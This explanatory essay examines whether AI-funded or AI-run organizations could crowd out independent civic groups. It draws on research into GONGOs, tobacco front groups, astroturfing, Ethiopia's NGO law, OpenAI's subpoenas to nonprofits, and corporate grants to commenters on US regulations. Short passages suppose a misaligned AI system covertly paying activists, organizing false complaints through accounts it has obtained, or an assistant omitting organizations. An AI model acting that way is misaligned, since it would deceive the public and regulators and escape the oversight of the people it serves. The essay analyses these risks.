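# Could AI-funded or AI-run organizations crowd out independent human groups?

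## Government-organized NGOs, front groups and the meaning of crowding out

Civil society means the charities, unions, campaign groups, patient associations and clubs that people form outside government and business. Some are less independent than they look, because a government set them up and chooses who runs them, or because a company pays for them and says little about it. A sponsor is anyone outside a group who pays for or directs it. In an independent group, the members or founders set the aims and pick the leaders. Sponsored groups crowd out independent ones when their presence causes the independent groups to lose money, a hearing or people's trust.

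Authoritarian governments have long crowded out independent groups on purpose. Companies have done some of this too, without a police force or registration office. AI companies and their investors can also pay for groups, AI tools can write letters in bulk, and an AI system might one day sponsor groups itself. How much of what governments do would work for them depends on which parts require a state.

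All these sponsors affect civic space. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, defines it as the legal, policy, institutional and practical conditions that people outside government need to get information, speak, organize and take part in public life. *Civil society space* (2024), from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), describes state authorities as the main actors with the power to shape that environment. This is plainly true of the law, but a group also needs to pay its staff and reach an audience, and a private sponsor can interfere with both.

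### GONGOs

In *Conceptualizing Government-Organized Non-Governmental Organizations*, Hasmath, Hildebrandt and Hsu (2019) identify a government-organized NGO, or GONGO, as one that began because a government wanted it and is led by people the government chose.

They then warn against relying too heavily on how an organization began. The March of Dimes, an American health charity, started as something close to a GONGO, operating out of Franklin Roosevelt's White House to fight polio. It later became independent and moved to birth defects and healthy pregnancies. The Amity Foundation in China began outside the state but now has strong ties to it. Classifying organizations by both their origin and their present ties to the state gives four types.

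| | A government founded it | A government did not found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong government ties now | Prototypical GONGO (Beijing NGO Association for International Exchanges) | Government-influenced NGO (Amity Foundation) |
| Weak government ties now | Spun-off GONGO (March of Dimes) | Grassroots NGO (Oxfam) |

An organization cannot change columns, but Hasmath and colleagues think organizations commonly change rows as their ties to government strengthen or weaken. These ties are financial (grants and payment for services) and political (above all, the registration a group needs to operate). The researchers do not yet have a measure of when a tie becomes strong. They also do not treat strong ties as proof that a group is worthless, and they cite research that found Azam, a Malaysian GONGO, capable of real work on development and environmental protection.

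The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva organization that trains activists to use the UN, has a more practical test. It asks whether a state effectively controls the group, through money, administration, law or politics, and whether the group consistently advances that state's positions and refrains from criticizing it (ISHR 2025). ISHR applies the test case by case because authoritarian states could use a blanket definition to narrow what counts as an NGO.

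The number of GONGOs depends heavily on the definition. ISHR concluded that nearly all of the 106 organizations headquartered in China with UN consultative status, which lets them attend meetings, speak and host events, appear to be GONGOs. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) counted 59 among 106 such organizations from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. ISHR accepts a legal or administrative link to a state or party organ as a sign of control, while ICIJ does not think the supervision that every Chinese NGO must accept is enough by itself.

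AI funding is likely to cause the same dispute. A group that gets ninety per cent of its budget from an AI company is probably controlled by that company, but this is not obvious for a group that gets five per cent. Hasmath and colleagues ask at what financial threshold an organization stops being an NGO, but they do not find one.

### Front groups and astroturfing

Front groups are the corporate counterpart of GONGOs. Gannon, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, describe the tobacco industry's front groups as organizations or coalitions that the companies create or fund, usually while hiding or playing down the connection. *Corporate practices and health* gives as one example the National Smokers' Alliance, which a public relations firm developed for the cigarette maker Philip Morris.

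A GONGO can be more open about its sponsor than a front group can. The China NGO Network for International Exchanges, which often speaks at the UN, has a constitution that commits it to the leadership of the Communist Party. A similar commitment to Philip Morris would have made a smokers' rights group much less useful to the company, because the group was supposed to look independent.

Astroturfing is the presentation of a sponsored campaign as spontaneous action by ordinary citizens. In *Inauthentic Authenticity*, Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) identify two features of it: the author stays hidden, and the campaign emphasizes its origin among the public. They also separate two questions that people often confuse, whether the sponsor is open about its role and whether the citizens are real. A company can secretly organize people who sincerely agree with it, or it can invent supporters.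 Both mislead officials about who is behind the campaign, but inventing supporters also misleads them about whether anyone holds the opinion.

Tobacco Tactics' *Astroturfing*, a page from researchers at the University of Bath, treats astroturfing as one specific use of front groups. That seems too narrow, because fake product reviews and bought "likes" don't require a group. Many front groups also don't present themselves as mass movements. One example in Tobacco Tactics' *Front Groups* is a retailers' alliance that a public relations firm created and ran, with someone from Philip Morris heavily involved in its daily management.

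The word "astroturfing" comes from AstroTurf, the artificial grass of the Houston Astrodome, and plays on "grass roots". People usually credit it to Lloyd Bentsen, a senator from Texas, in 1985, but accounts of the story differ. In the version Alloing and colleagues give, which they doubt is accurate, he was describing letters against a tax on alcohol. Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021) reprints the Washington Post's text of 7 August 1985, which quotes Bentsen as saying, "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf." In that text, the letters came from opponents of taxes on fringe benefits and life insurance. The insurance lobby had spent more than $5 million and generated 1.6 million pieces of mail.

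The alcohol version also has a source. *Astroturf* (Barrett, 2004), a post to a linguists' mailing list, reproduces an April 1986 item in which Bentsen used the image again, this time about newspaper coupons from the liquor industry. The senders of a third of the 190 coupons that reached his office had altered them to support the tax. The writer Sam Smith had used the metaphor before Bentsen, against would-be populist politicians in June 1972, according to Word Histories.

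Bentsen saw through the insurers' campaign, and many of the legislators writing the tax bill called it overkill. But Time's *Peddling Influence*, which puts the mailing at 7 million preprinted cards, judged the campaign a success by the time the bill passed the House that December. That success can't be attributed to the cards alone, because the insurers also ran television spots and rallied agents around the country. Time was also relying at least partly on the lobby's own estimate of what it had won back. Still, a sponsor can get much of what it wants even when an official recognizes that the mail was generated.

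### Four kinds of crowding out

More sponsored groups need not mean fewer or weaker independent ones. In their article on GONGOs, Hasmath and colleagues say it "remains to be seen" whether these groups will squeeze out other NGOs or make the field more plural. To establish whether crowding out has occurred in a given case, one has to specify what the independent groups lost, and they can lose at least four different things.

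Displacement is the loss of money, staff or members. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria spent about $800 million in China before it left in 2013. Hasmath and colleagues cite a figure of about 40 per cent for the share that went to Chinese GONGOs, or roughly $320 million. This may not have displaced grassroots groups, since we can't tell from the figure what they would have received if there had been no GONGOs to fund, or whether the Fund would have spent the money in China at all. Measuring displacement properly would mean tracking the income, payroll and membership of independent groups before and after a sponsored rival arrives, and comparing them with similar groups in places where none did. Displacement could be zero if the sponsor brings new money and hires people who would not have worked for anyone else.

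A captured group survives, often with more money than before, but its agenda changes. Funders can influence the agenda by earmarking a grant or threatening to end it. *Corporate practices and health* calls companies' co-option of consumer groups, patient groups and think tanks "civil society capture". Its examples include patient organizations, founded and funded by drug companies, that may press insurers to pay for a medicine regardless of how well it works. Strictly, though, a group founded by a company belongs with the front groups, because it had no earlier agenda to change.

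One could measure capture by comparing how a group's campaigns changed after it took the money with how those of similar unfunded groups changed over the same period. Sponsors look for groups that already agree with them, so agreement alone proves little. It is stronger evidence if a group never criticizes its sponsor. ISHR found that from 2018 to 2024 none of the Chinese GONGOs it identified at the UN Human Rights Council delivered a statement critical of China's human rights practices. One could likewise check whether a company-funded group has ever criticized the company.

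Drowning out happens when an independent group speaks but fewer people hear it, or when it cannot get a turn to speak. This is unusually easy to measure at the Human Rights Council, which periodically reviews every country's record and gives NGOs ten speaking slots when it adopts the outcome. For China's review in March 2019, 16 Chinese GONGOs signed up and got six of the ten slots. In June 2024, 26 signed up and got five. Across all of 2024, only about one in 25 NGO statements at the Council came from a Chinese GONGO, so the crowding was worst in the sessions where China had the most to lose.

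Written evidence shows a similar pattern. In 2023, GONGOs or groups that appeared to be GONGOs sent 44 of the 89 submissions to a UN committee's review of China on economic and social rights, and 41 of the 82 to another on discrimination against women. Unlike taking a slot, filing a document doesn't directly displace another group, so it does harm only if the committee runs out of time or patience.

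Measuring crowding out requires knowing both a group's share of slots or pages and whether it influenced its audience. The evidence that GONGOs influence their audiences is weak. One diplomat from the Global South told ISHR that the groups take space from people with something legitimate to say, but added, "I would not overstate their impact". A Western diplomat doubted that anyone could believe them. The shares also reflect more than volume, because China has two advantages that a private sponsor lacks. It sits on the UN committee that admits NGOs, and some of its critics stay away because they fear for their families.

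An independent group is discredited when its audience hears it but does not believe it. One way to discredit a group is to attack it directly. In March 2020, China's UN mission held an exhibition at the Palais des Nations, the UN's seat in Geneva, co-sponsored by a leading GONGO. A video there ridiculed the evidence that Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an independent network, had used to estimate how many Uyghurs China was detaining.

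The other way GONGOs can crowd out independent groups is by resembling them, which requires no attack. According to an article reposted on humanrightsdefenders.blog, GONGOs have flooded UN reviews with so many reports that the experts find it hard to know which sources to trust. This conflicts with the view of the diplomats who find GONGOs easy to spot, but both may be right. A diplomat in Geneva hears the same speakers year after year, while a committee member with 89 documents to read has less to go on. The UN human rights office told ICIJ that it cannot start sorting "authentic" from "non-authentic" NGOs, and that trying to do so would be open to abuse.

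Researchers could measure discredit by comparing how much officials or the public trust a genuine group before and after learning that imitations exist. Independent groups fare worst when people know that fakes exist but cannot identify them, because the sensible response is then to trust every group less.

### Three kinds of AI sponsor

"AI-funded or AI-run" covers three situations that have less in common than the phrase suggests.

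AI companies, their investors and their executives can fund groups that people run. This practice does not depend on AI technology. Companies with an interest in regulation fund think tanks, associations or citizens' campaigns, as tobacco and insurance companies did. The questions to answer are how much the company paid, whether it disclosed the payment and what the group did afterwards.

A human client, such as a property developer or a foreign ministry with no stake in AI, can also use AI tools to campaign on any subject. AI changes the cost of such campaigns. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) argues that generative AI makes it cheaper to produce and spread political messages and to make one actor's messages look as if they come from a wide range of individuals. It cites a study in which state legislators could not tell AI-written emails from human ones. The insurers of 1985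 paid about three dollars for each piece of mail, based on their total reported spending, and Bentsen recognized the text at once as generated.

An AI system could also sponsor groups for its own ends. Such a system would most likely be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It could pay human activists who had no idea where the money came from, without running the groups itself. Conversely, an AI system could do all the daily work of an organization sponsored by an ordinary human client. An alarming finding about who sponsors a group therefore does not establish who runs it, or vice versa.

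The existing evidence covers company funding and human clients using AI tools, so conclusions about an AI system acting for itself are inferences from those two cases. A charity deciding whether to accept a grant, or a clerk sorting a legislator's mail, responds to the money or the letter and often cannot see who is behind it. The results human sponsors have achieved should therefore be a fair guide to how people would respond to a hidden AI sponsor. They are weak evidence about whether an AI system would want to sponsor anyone, how it would get and hold the money, or how long it could go unnoticed.

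## Controls that only a state can impose

Governments often support their own groups while restricting independent ones, which makes it hard to tell whether the support or the restrictions harmed the independent groups. It helps to ask whether a method would still work if its sponsor could not refuse registration, punish anyone or compel anyone. If it would not, then an AI company, a client using AI tools or an AI system with its own aims can't use it without getting a state to act on its behalf.

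### Registration

A sponsor without state power could not use registration rules like China's to block rival groups. Under regulations dating from 1998, a group seeking legal status normally needs a government or party body in its field to agree to supervise it, and then needs the civil affairs authorities to register it. Those authorities may refuse a group if a similar one already exists in the same area and they see no need for another, so officials can cite an existing GONGO as a reason to reject an independent rival. Hasmath and colleagues mention easier registration as one advantage GONGOs have over grassroots NGOs.

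A private sponsor can also enter a field first, set up ten groups and take all the good names, but it can't stop someone else from starting another group.

Other governments can refuse groups on vague grounds. Carnegie Endowment's *Civil Society Under Assault* (2017) says Russia's 2006 NGO law let officials turn away any organization whose goals threatened the country's "unique character" or "cultural heritage", among other things. Ethiopia's 2009 law let officials refuse a group likely to serve purposes "prejudicial to public peace, welfare or good order", according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which works on laws governing NGOs.

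Refusal matters mainly because the state can punish groups that operate without registration. When Egypt ordered all civil society groups to register again in 2014, many rights groups missed the deadline and kept working. The authorities did not enforce the deadline, but they could still do so later.

### Foreign-agent laws and prosecution

A foreign-agent law makes groups that take money from abroad register under a hostile label. Russia's is the best known, but CIVICUS's *Cutting civil society's lifeline* traces the approach back to Zimbabwe. In 2004, its ruling party passed a bill that would have banned foreign civil society organizations, though President Robert Mugabe never signed it.

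The Russian law came into force in November 2012. It covered organizations that received or planned to receive foreign money and engaged in "political activities", a term it left extremely vague. They had to identify themselves in everything they published as "foreign agents", a phrase that in Russian suggests a spy or traitor.

At first the law relied on groups to register themselves, and almost all refused. In March 2013 prosecutors began a wave of inspections that reached more than 500 groups in 49 regions. From May 2014 the justice ministry could add groups to the register against their will. By June 2016 at least 108 organizations had faced proceedings for failing to register, with fines of up to 500,000 rubles, or about $8,800. A group on the register also risked a fine for every report or website that did not carry the label.

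State media called foreign-funded groups traitors throughout this period. A private sponsor with enough money could run a similar campaign against its critics, but it could not make them print the accusation on their own reports or fine them for refusing. The Russian government also couldn't get groups to adopt the label until it used force, and even then the groups went to court or gave up their formal status to avoid it.

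Egypt relied more heavily on criminal law. A prosecution known as Case 173 targeted 41 human rights organizations, and in September 2016 a court froze the personal assets of five activists and the funds of three NGOs. Security services imposed at least 84 travel bans on lawyers, academics and activists between June 2014 and November 2016. The Ministry of Social Solidarity also shut more than 1,500 religious organizations and in some cases ordered their offices and money transferred to a fund for "legally recognized" groups.

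Prosecution also affects who gets heard. In November 2014, seven outspoken Egyptian groups withdrew from the UN's review of their country, days before it took place, because they feared reprisals. A private sponsor might send enough speakers to fill a session, but it would find it much harder to frighten the other speakers into staying away.

### Corporatism and pluralism

Registration rules can keep out individual critics, and they can also determine who speaks for a whole section of society. *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (Schmitter, 1974) defines corporatism as a system in which the state recognizes or licenses a limited number of organizations, each with a monopoly on representing one category of people. There might be one association for doctors and one for farmers, each with compulsory membership. In return for the monopoly, each organization accepts controls on who leads it and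 what it demands.

Under pluralism, by contrast, any number of groups can form, compete for voluntary members and choose their own subjects. The state does not license or subsidize them or control their choice of leaders, and none of them has a monopoly. Schmitter presents both as ideal types that may not perfectly match any real country.

Corporatism does not require a dictatorship. Schmitter's list of 14 broadly corporatist countries includes Sweden and Switzerland as well as Spain and Portugal, which were then under authoritarian rule. *Theories and Practices of Neocorporatism* (Streeck et al., 2005) distinguishes state corporatism, in which dictatorships used official bodies to pass down the wishes of a governing party, from postwar European corporatism, in which groups organized more voluntarily and accepted that parliament came first.

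Compulsory membership gives an organization a steady income and a claim to speak for everyone in a trade. A private sponsor can imitate this by offering members something useful, such as cheap insurance. But members who dislike its actions can leave, and the group can't collect dues from people who never joined.

Reserved seats are a less clear-cut case, since anyone who runs a forum can decide who sits in it. President Vladimir Putin created Russia's Public Chamber, an advisory body of 126 appointed members, after the Beslan school siege of 2004. Officials then encouraged civil society organizations to deal with the chamber instead of the government directly, but many independent groups refused to cooperate. The chamber itself showed some independence when it declined to endorse the foreign-agent law. An AI company could likewise appoint its own advisory council, but it could not make a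 legislature consult that council or stop anyone else from writing to a legislator.

A state can use tax privileges to subsidize some groups and penalize others. In 2008 Putin cut the number of foreign and international organizations that could give tax-free grants in Russia from 101 to 12. A private donor can match the value of a tax break for the groups it likes, but it cannot make everyone else's donations more expensive.

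Schmitter's definition of pluralism doesn't mention private sponsors. If one AI company paid for every group that campaigned on AI, the field could still count as pluralist, even though hardly any group would be independent. The practical difference from corporatism is that people who disliked the arrangement could immediately start another group.

The table sorts the main methods by what a sponsor needs in order to use them.

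| Method | Power it needs | Does it work without state authority? | Nearest private equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing registration | State authority | No | Exclusion from a large online platform |
| Foreign-agent label | State authority, plus money for publicity | Only the publicity | A campaign accusing critics of having hidden backers |
| Prosecution, asset freezes and travel bans | State authority | No | Lawsuits and subpoenas |
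| Compulsory membership | State authority | No | Benefits that attract voluntary members |
| Reserved consultative seats | Control of the forum | Only in the sponsor's own forum | A company advisory council |
| Tax privileges | State authority | No | Grants and matched donations |
| Steering existing groups through grants | Money | Yes | Corporate and foundation grants |
| Founding new groups | Money and staff | Yes | Front groups |
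| Filling speaking slots | Staff and admission to the forum | Yes, once admitted | Paid or recruited speakers at public hearings |
| Flooding officials with submissions | Message volume | Yes | Mass comment campaigns |
| Posting in bulk online | Staff and message volume | Yes | Astroturfing |

AI tools make staff work and messages cheaper, so they help with the methods in the last few rows, but they do not give anyone the power to refuse a registration or freeze a bank account.

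### Ethiopia's 2009 law

Ethiopia is a useful example of that power because researchers counted the organizations there before and after a restrictive law. The Charities and Societies Proclamation of 2009 barred groups working on subjects such as human rights and gender equality from getting more than 10 per cent of their money from abroad. Breaking it was a crime, and Amnesty International's *Ethiopia* (2016) records that the authorities used the law to freeze more than $1 million belonging to the country's two leading human rights organizations.

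Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2015), in *Who Survived?*, found that most local human rights groups disappeared. So did most "briefcase" NGOs, which were shams that had grown up around foreign money. The survivors either rebranded themselves or moved to subjects the law still allowed. The study is a single-country case study, for which Dupuy and colleagues interviewed people in Ethiopia and human rights activists and experts elsewhere. Shanahan (2023), in *Restrictions and Reforms*, cites its counts of registered organizations:

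| | 2009 | 2011 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local NGOs | 2,275 | 1,701 | −25% |
| International NGOs | 266 | 262 | −2% |

These figures don't give the law's exact effect, because there was no comparison country and some of the 574 missing local groups might have closed anyway. The public may also have lost nothing when a briefcase NGO closed. The counts also don't show how much some surviving groups were weakened. Ethiopia's Human Rights Council, an independent monitoring group, closed nine of its twelve branch offices and went from 17 field investigators to four, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Ethiopian Women Lawyers Association cut 70 per cent of its staff and shut its hotline.

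Many other groups stayed open by changing what they worked on or how they described it. In a 2011 survey of 32 NGOs, 70 per cent of the development organizations and 44 per cent of the human rights organizations had changed their mandates and activities to keep their foreign funding. The sample was small, and such a survey can hardly reach groups that have already closed. Some of the changes were mostly cosmetic. ActionAid's Ethiopian branch replaced a mission statement titled "Rights to End Poverty" with one about poor people taking part in decisions. Others changed the work itself. The Organization for Social Justice Ethiopia renamed itself the Organization for Social Development and moved from human rights and voter education to corporate social responsibility.

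Gebre (2017), in *Reality Checks*, objects that the literature makes Ethiopian civil society sound defunct when the overwhelming majority of groups worked on development and services, often successfully. Carnegie's evidence partly supports him, since the number of such groups grew in the six years after the law. But the law did remove the part of the sector that argued with the government. Many development and service groups had to give up work on national policy, and a rule that capped administrative costs at 30 per cent of the budget initially counted even fuel and drivers' pay as administration.

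Election monitoring in Ethiopia shows how a government can use a restriction and a friendly group together. In 2005 Ethiopia's Human Rights Council sent out 1,550 observers. To register again under the new law, it had to remove election observation and voter education from its statute. The largest authorized domestic observer group in 2010 was a consortium of mass organizations aligned with the ruling party. It declared the election free and fair after the party won 99.6 per cent, while EU observers concluded that the election fell short of international standards. If the government had sponsored the consortium without restricting the council, Ethiopians would probably have had two domestic reports to compare.

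Ethiopia replaced the law in 2019, so comparing conditions before and after provides a rough check on the law's effects. ICNL's *From Legal Reform to Institutional Practice* (2026) draws on case studies of 11 organizations. Ten named renewed access to foreign money as the most important change, and seven described less self-censorship. Advocacy groups also reported returning to work they had suspended or avoided. These are self-reports from groups that still existed, but they are consistent with the earlier losses. According to ICNL, Ethiopia had 2,460 registered local organizations by July 2021, but a different agency kept that register, so the count may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Modern Diplomacy's *Ethiopia’s Civil Society at a Crossroads* (2025) discusses proposed amendments that could undo some of the reform.

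A private funder could do similar damage to a single group by paying for most of its budget and then leaving, but the group could look for another funder. Ethiopian rights groups lost nearly all their foreign funders at once, and income from film screenings and music evenings did not cover even basic costs. *Are Donors Really Responding?* (2023) uses data on every country that received aid from 1981 to 2012 and finds that, overall, donors scale back when governments pass laws against NGOs. Private sponsors have no comparable way to make a group's other donors withdraw.

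### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Private actors can use some state power through the courts. A company can sue a critic for defamation, and the critic has to pay a lawyer even if the claim is weak. The company can also demand documents from people it is not suing. In American federal courts, a lawyer in a case can issue a subpoena for them without asking a judge. The recipient can object, and the judge can narrow or cancel the demand, but a recipient who ignores it risks a penalty for contempt.

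OpenAI used subpoenas in this way in 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the company and was challenging its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. In counterclaims filed that April, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of trying to take the company down. It then subpoenaed small nonprofits that had criticized the restructuring. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* reports that at least seven received subpoenas. Six were not involved in the lawsuit, and another had filed a brief supporting Musk.

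The seventh was Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy and was then supporting SB 53, a California AI safety bill. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. In the subpoena to Encode, OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding the group, and for the group's communications with Musk and with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed and accused OpenAI of intimidation.

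OpenAI said it wanted to know who was paying its critics. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, its lawyer Ann O'Leary said that the groups kept avoiding the question and that their backers might own stakes in competitors. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had made itself part of the dispute by siding with Musk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he added that having a sheriff serve the subpoenas was standard, that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that the company had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how the bill should fit with other standards.

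OpenAI's suspicion was plausible in principle, because companies do create groups to attack their competitors or regulators. A court order is one of the few ways to make a front group reveal its sponsor. The request to Encode had some connection to the case, because Encode had filed a brief in it. It is less clear why the six others had to produce donor information and every communication that mentioned Musk, Meta or Zuckerberg. OpenAI suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The couple behind that company told reporters they had named it after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

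The groups denied that Musk had funded them. Some reported that insurers had turned them down and legal work had slowed them, so a subpoena can hurt a small organization even when it has nothing to hide. These are the groups' own accounts, and the harm did not stop Encode's campaign for SB 53, which became law that autumn.

Like the Russian inspections, OpenAI's demands force a group with a few employees to stop work and look for documents. But OpenAI could not close or fine the groups, and it needed an existing lawsuit to make its demands. The recipients could also go to a judge or complain in public, and when they did, some of OpenAI's own employees questioned the tactic. Russian groups could go to court too, but the courts generally sided with the government.

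All of this is inference when applied to an AI system acting for itself. No legal system gives an AI standing to sue in its own name, so it would need a person or company to act as the party. If it had one, or if a human client wanted to harass several critics at once, AI drafting would make the paperwork cheaper for the plaintiff. The critics could use the same tools to respond, but they would still have to spend time on cases they had not chosen.

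### Exclusion from a platform

A large online platform may be the closest private equivalent to a registration office. It can remove a group's page, refuse its advertisements or show its posts to fewer people, often with little explanation. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia during a dispute over a law that would make it pay publishers, and the block also wiped the pages of charities and state health departments. Facebook said it had not meant to include them and restored the pages. Few registration offices could cut organizations off from their followers across a whole country within hours, as Facebook did.

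Exclusion of this kind is only partly equivalent to licensing. The charities kept their bank accounts, staff and legal right to operate, and they could still reach people by email or through another site. How much a group loses depends on how many of its supporters it can reach only through that platform. A neighborhood association whose members know each other might barely notice, while a national campaign that recruits entirely through one social network could lose most of its audience. Platforms come closer to licensing when they require proof of identity before a group can advertise or raise money.

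Some AI companies, unlike most sponsors, own platforms. Google and Meta both control services that groups use to find supporters, and both develop AI models that those groups might criticize. An AI company without a social network could have a weaker form of this power if people came to rely on its assistant to tell them which organizations work on a problem, because the assistant could leave some out. The evidence here does not show that this has happened.

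A sponsor that owns no platform can still try to use someone else's. Platforms act on user complaints, and people already organize false complaints to get opponents suspended. This takes only accounts and many messages, so a client with AI tools could plausibly do it, and so could an AI system that had obtained its own accounts. The platform would then exclude the target, much as a court enforces a subpoena that a company sends.

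## Money given to existing groups

A sponsor can give money to a group that it can't close or take to court. The group keeps its name, members and reputation, so officials who would distrust a new front group may still trust this one.

### How a grant changes a group

A tenants' association might raise $100,000 a year from its members and campaign on rents, evictions and the AI software that landlords use to screen applicants. A company that makes such software might then offer the association $50,000 a year.

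The company probably chose this association because the two already agree about something, or because the association cares more about rents than about screening. Tenants' groups that campaign mainly against the software get nothing. Even if the money doesn't change what the association says, the association can now say it more often than the groups the company passed over.

The association then hires an organizer and moves to a bigger office. Before the grant it could manage without the company's money, but now it would have to lay someone off if the grant ended. It may also put less effort into asking members for donations, which makes the grant harder to replace.

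The association's priorities can change without the company asking for anything. Staff write proposals on subjects they expect the company to like, and they delay a critical report on screening until the company has renewed the grant. Some funders are more direct. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) reports that Peabody Coal frequently donated to the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, a Black civil rights organization, but stopped after the branch opposed fossil fuel interests in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch president asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends".

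Finally, the money makes the association's leadership positions more attractive. People with degrees and professional contacts start to seek them, and paid staff may take over work that members used to do. After a few years, the people who remember why the association cared about screening software may have left.

### Donations and comments on US regulations

Some of the best statistical evidence on capture comes from American rulemaking. Before a federal agency adopts a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments on it. Companies and nonprofits both comment, and officials may trust nonprofits more because they have no profits to protect.

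Bertrand and colleagues matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax filings of company foundations. Their data covered 892 large companies that had commented, and about 11,000 nonprofits that had commented and had received money from at least one of the foundations. They looked for "co-commenting", in which a company and a nonprofit comment on the same rule in the same year.

A nonprofit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in that year or the year before. This estimate compares each pair with itself in other years, so it doesn't simply reflect lasting shared interests, such as those of drug companies and health charities. But only 0.175 per cent of possible pairs commented on the same rule in a given year, and a recent donation added 0.133 percentage points, or about 13 cases per 10,000 pairs. When the researchers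 also allowed for how active each company and nonprofit was that year, the increase fell to 46 per cent.

The base rate is so low because most of the possible pairs of companies and nonprofits have nothing to do with each other. Co-commenting looks much more common when measured as a share of a company's comments. For about one in ten of the average company's comments, a nonprofit it had recently funded commented on the same rule.

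The researchers then measured how similar the comments were, using software that compares the words in two documents and gives more weight to unusual ones. After a donation, a nonprofit's comments were more similar to the company's than was usual for that pair, by 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation. The shift is small and statistically significant only at the loose 10 per cent level. A comparison that did not hold the pair constant gave a smaller but more precise estimate of 4.7 per cent.

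For example, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve poorer families' access to housing and credit. The next year, both commented on a rule that would make lenders keep part of the risk on many of the mortgages they issued. Both argued that strict standards for exempting loans from the rule would stop people from buying homes. Greenlining had its own obvious reason to think so, and Bertrand and colleagues do not accuse anyone of deception.

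Comments with similar wording could still express opposite opinions, so the researchers also scored how negative each comment was. Donations made no consistent difference to how closely the company's and the nonprofit's scores matched. Grantees were therefore probably not, in general, using their donors' vocabulary to attack them, but there is also no sign that their tone grew friendlier.

Agencies publish a discussion explaining their final rules. When a recent grantee had commented alongside a company, this discussion was closer to the company's own comment by about 16 per cent of a standard deviation, and agencies cited the company by name 33 per cent more often. The citation result comes only from agencies that regularly name commenters, and it is much weaker across all agencies. Controlling for the company's spending on lobbying the agency barely changed either result.

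This is evidence that companies got more attention, but not that they got the rule they wanted, since an agency can discuss an argument at length in order to reject it. Bertrand and colleagues did not compare comments with the legal text of the rules because the two differ too much in form.

### Comments for sale, or help for allies

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. In "comments for sale," nonprofits change what they tell regulators in return for money. In "comments facilitation," a company finds a nonprofit that already agrees with it about a coming rule and funds the nonprofit so that it can comment.

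They doubt that facilitation explains everything, because similarity rose after a donation even when they compared the same pair over time, or similar companies and nonprofits before the same agency. To produce this pattern only by helping allies, companies would have to spot each moment of agreement and donate in time. That seems demanding, though some large companies could probably manage it because they employ people to follow agencies every day.

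Individual cases give stronger evidence that donors can buy a group's support. The NAACP's Florida conference received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. The utility doubled its donations in 2014, while it was pressing the state to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken energy-efficiency goals. That year the conference filed comments that repeated the utility's lobbying material word for word, and the state commission cited those comments in a ruling that cut efficiency goals by 90 per cent. The organization's director later said it was clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities' position.

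Such cases come from journalists, campaigners and court files, so they show that comments are sometimes for sale without showing how often.

Facilitation can mislead a regulator too. Suppose ten nonprofits support a rule, ten oppose it, and none can afford to comment. If a company pays for the ten opponents to comment, the regulator hears from ten groups on one side and none on the other, although nobody has changed their mind. The regulator could correct for this if it knew about the grants, but it usually doesn't. Bertrand and colleagues quote a Monsanto executive who wrote, about advocates for the company's weedkiller Roundup, that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background".

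Bertrand and colleagues estimate that firms in their sample gave $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same regulations as they did, about 47 per cent of what the firms spent on lobbying the same agencies. Much of this money surely went to ordinary charity, but the figure leaves out companies' direct gifts and gifts from their executives, which the researchers could not trace.

Grantees face consequences if people find out about the money. When the gay rights organization GLAAD endorsed AT&T's proposed merger with T-Mobile, the endorsement made headlines and revealed that GLAAD had taken AT&T money. Its president and six board members resigned. The NAACP's national office came to oppose its branches' funding from energy companies, and in 2019 it published a paper warning them about how fossil fuel companies try to win over local groups.

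### Women's groups in Kenya

The American study can't completely separate the effect of a grant from the reasons a company gave it. *Outside Funding of Community Organizations* (Gugerty and Kremer, 2000) avoids this problem because a nonprofit chose at random which groups to help first. The paper covers 80 women's groups in rural western Kenya, which on average had about 21 members and were nearly seven years old. Members farmed together, saved together and helped each other in emergencies. The nonprofit wanted to strengthen the groups but could not afford to support them all at once, so it started with 40. Each received help worth about $674, or roughly $32 a member.

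The help did little to strengthen the groups. Members of the funded groups were more satisfied with their leaders, but they did not attend more meetings or do more to help each other or community projects. Their farm output rose by far less than the value of the supplies they received.

The membership changed more. Younger and better-educated women joined, as did women with formal jobs and people from outside the village. Newcomers, men and educated women took important leadership positions, although women had held 97 per cent of the top posts before the program. Older women, the most disadvantaged members, left at a rate two-thirds higher than in the groups still waiting for money, and twice as many members left because of conflict as in those groups. Those who left got no compensation for the time and profits they had put into the group, while newcomers paid far less to join than their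 share of the new assets was worth.

Gugerty and Kremer explain this with a simple model. A group that can offer more attracts stronger applicants, and its members prefer to admit people who can contribute more. Over time, the better-off end up in the strongest groups, and the poor end up in weaker groups or none.

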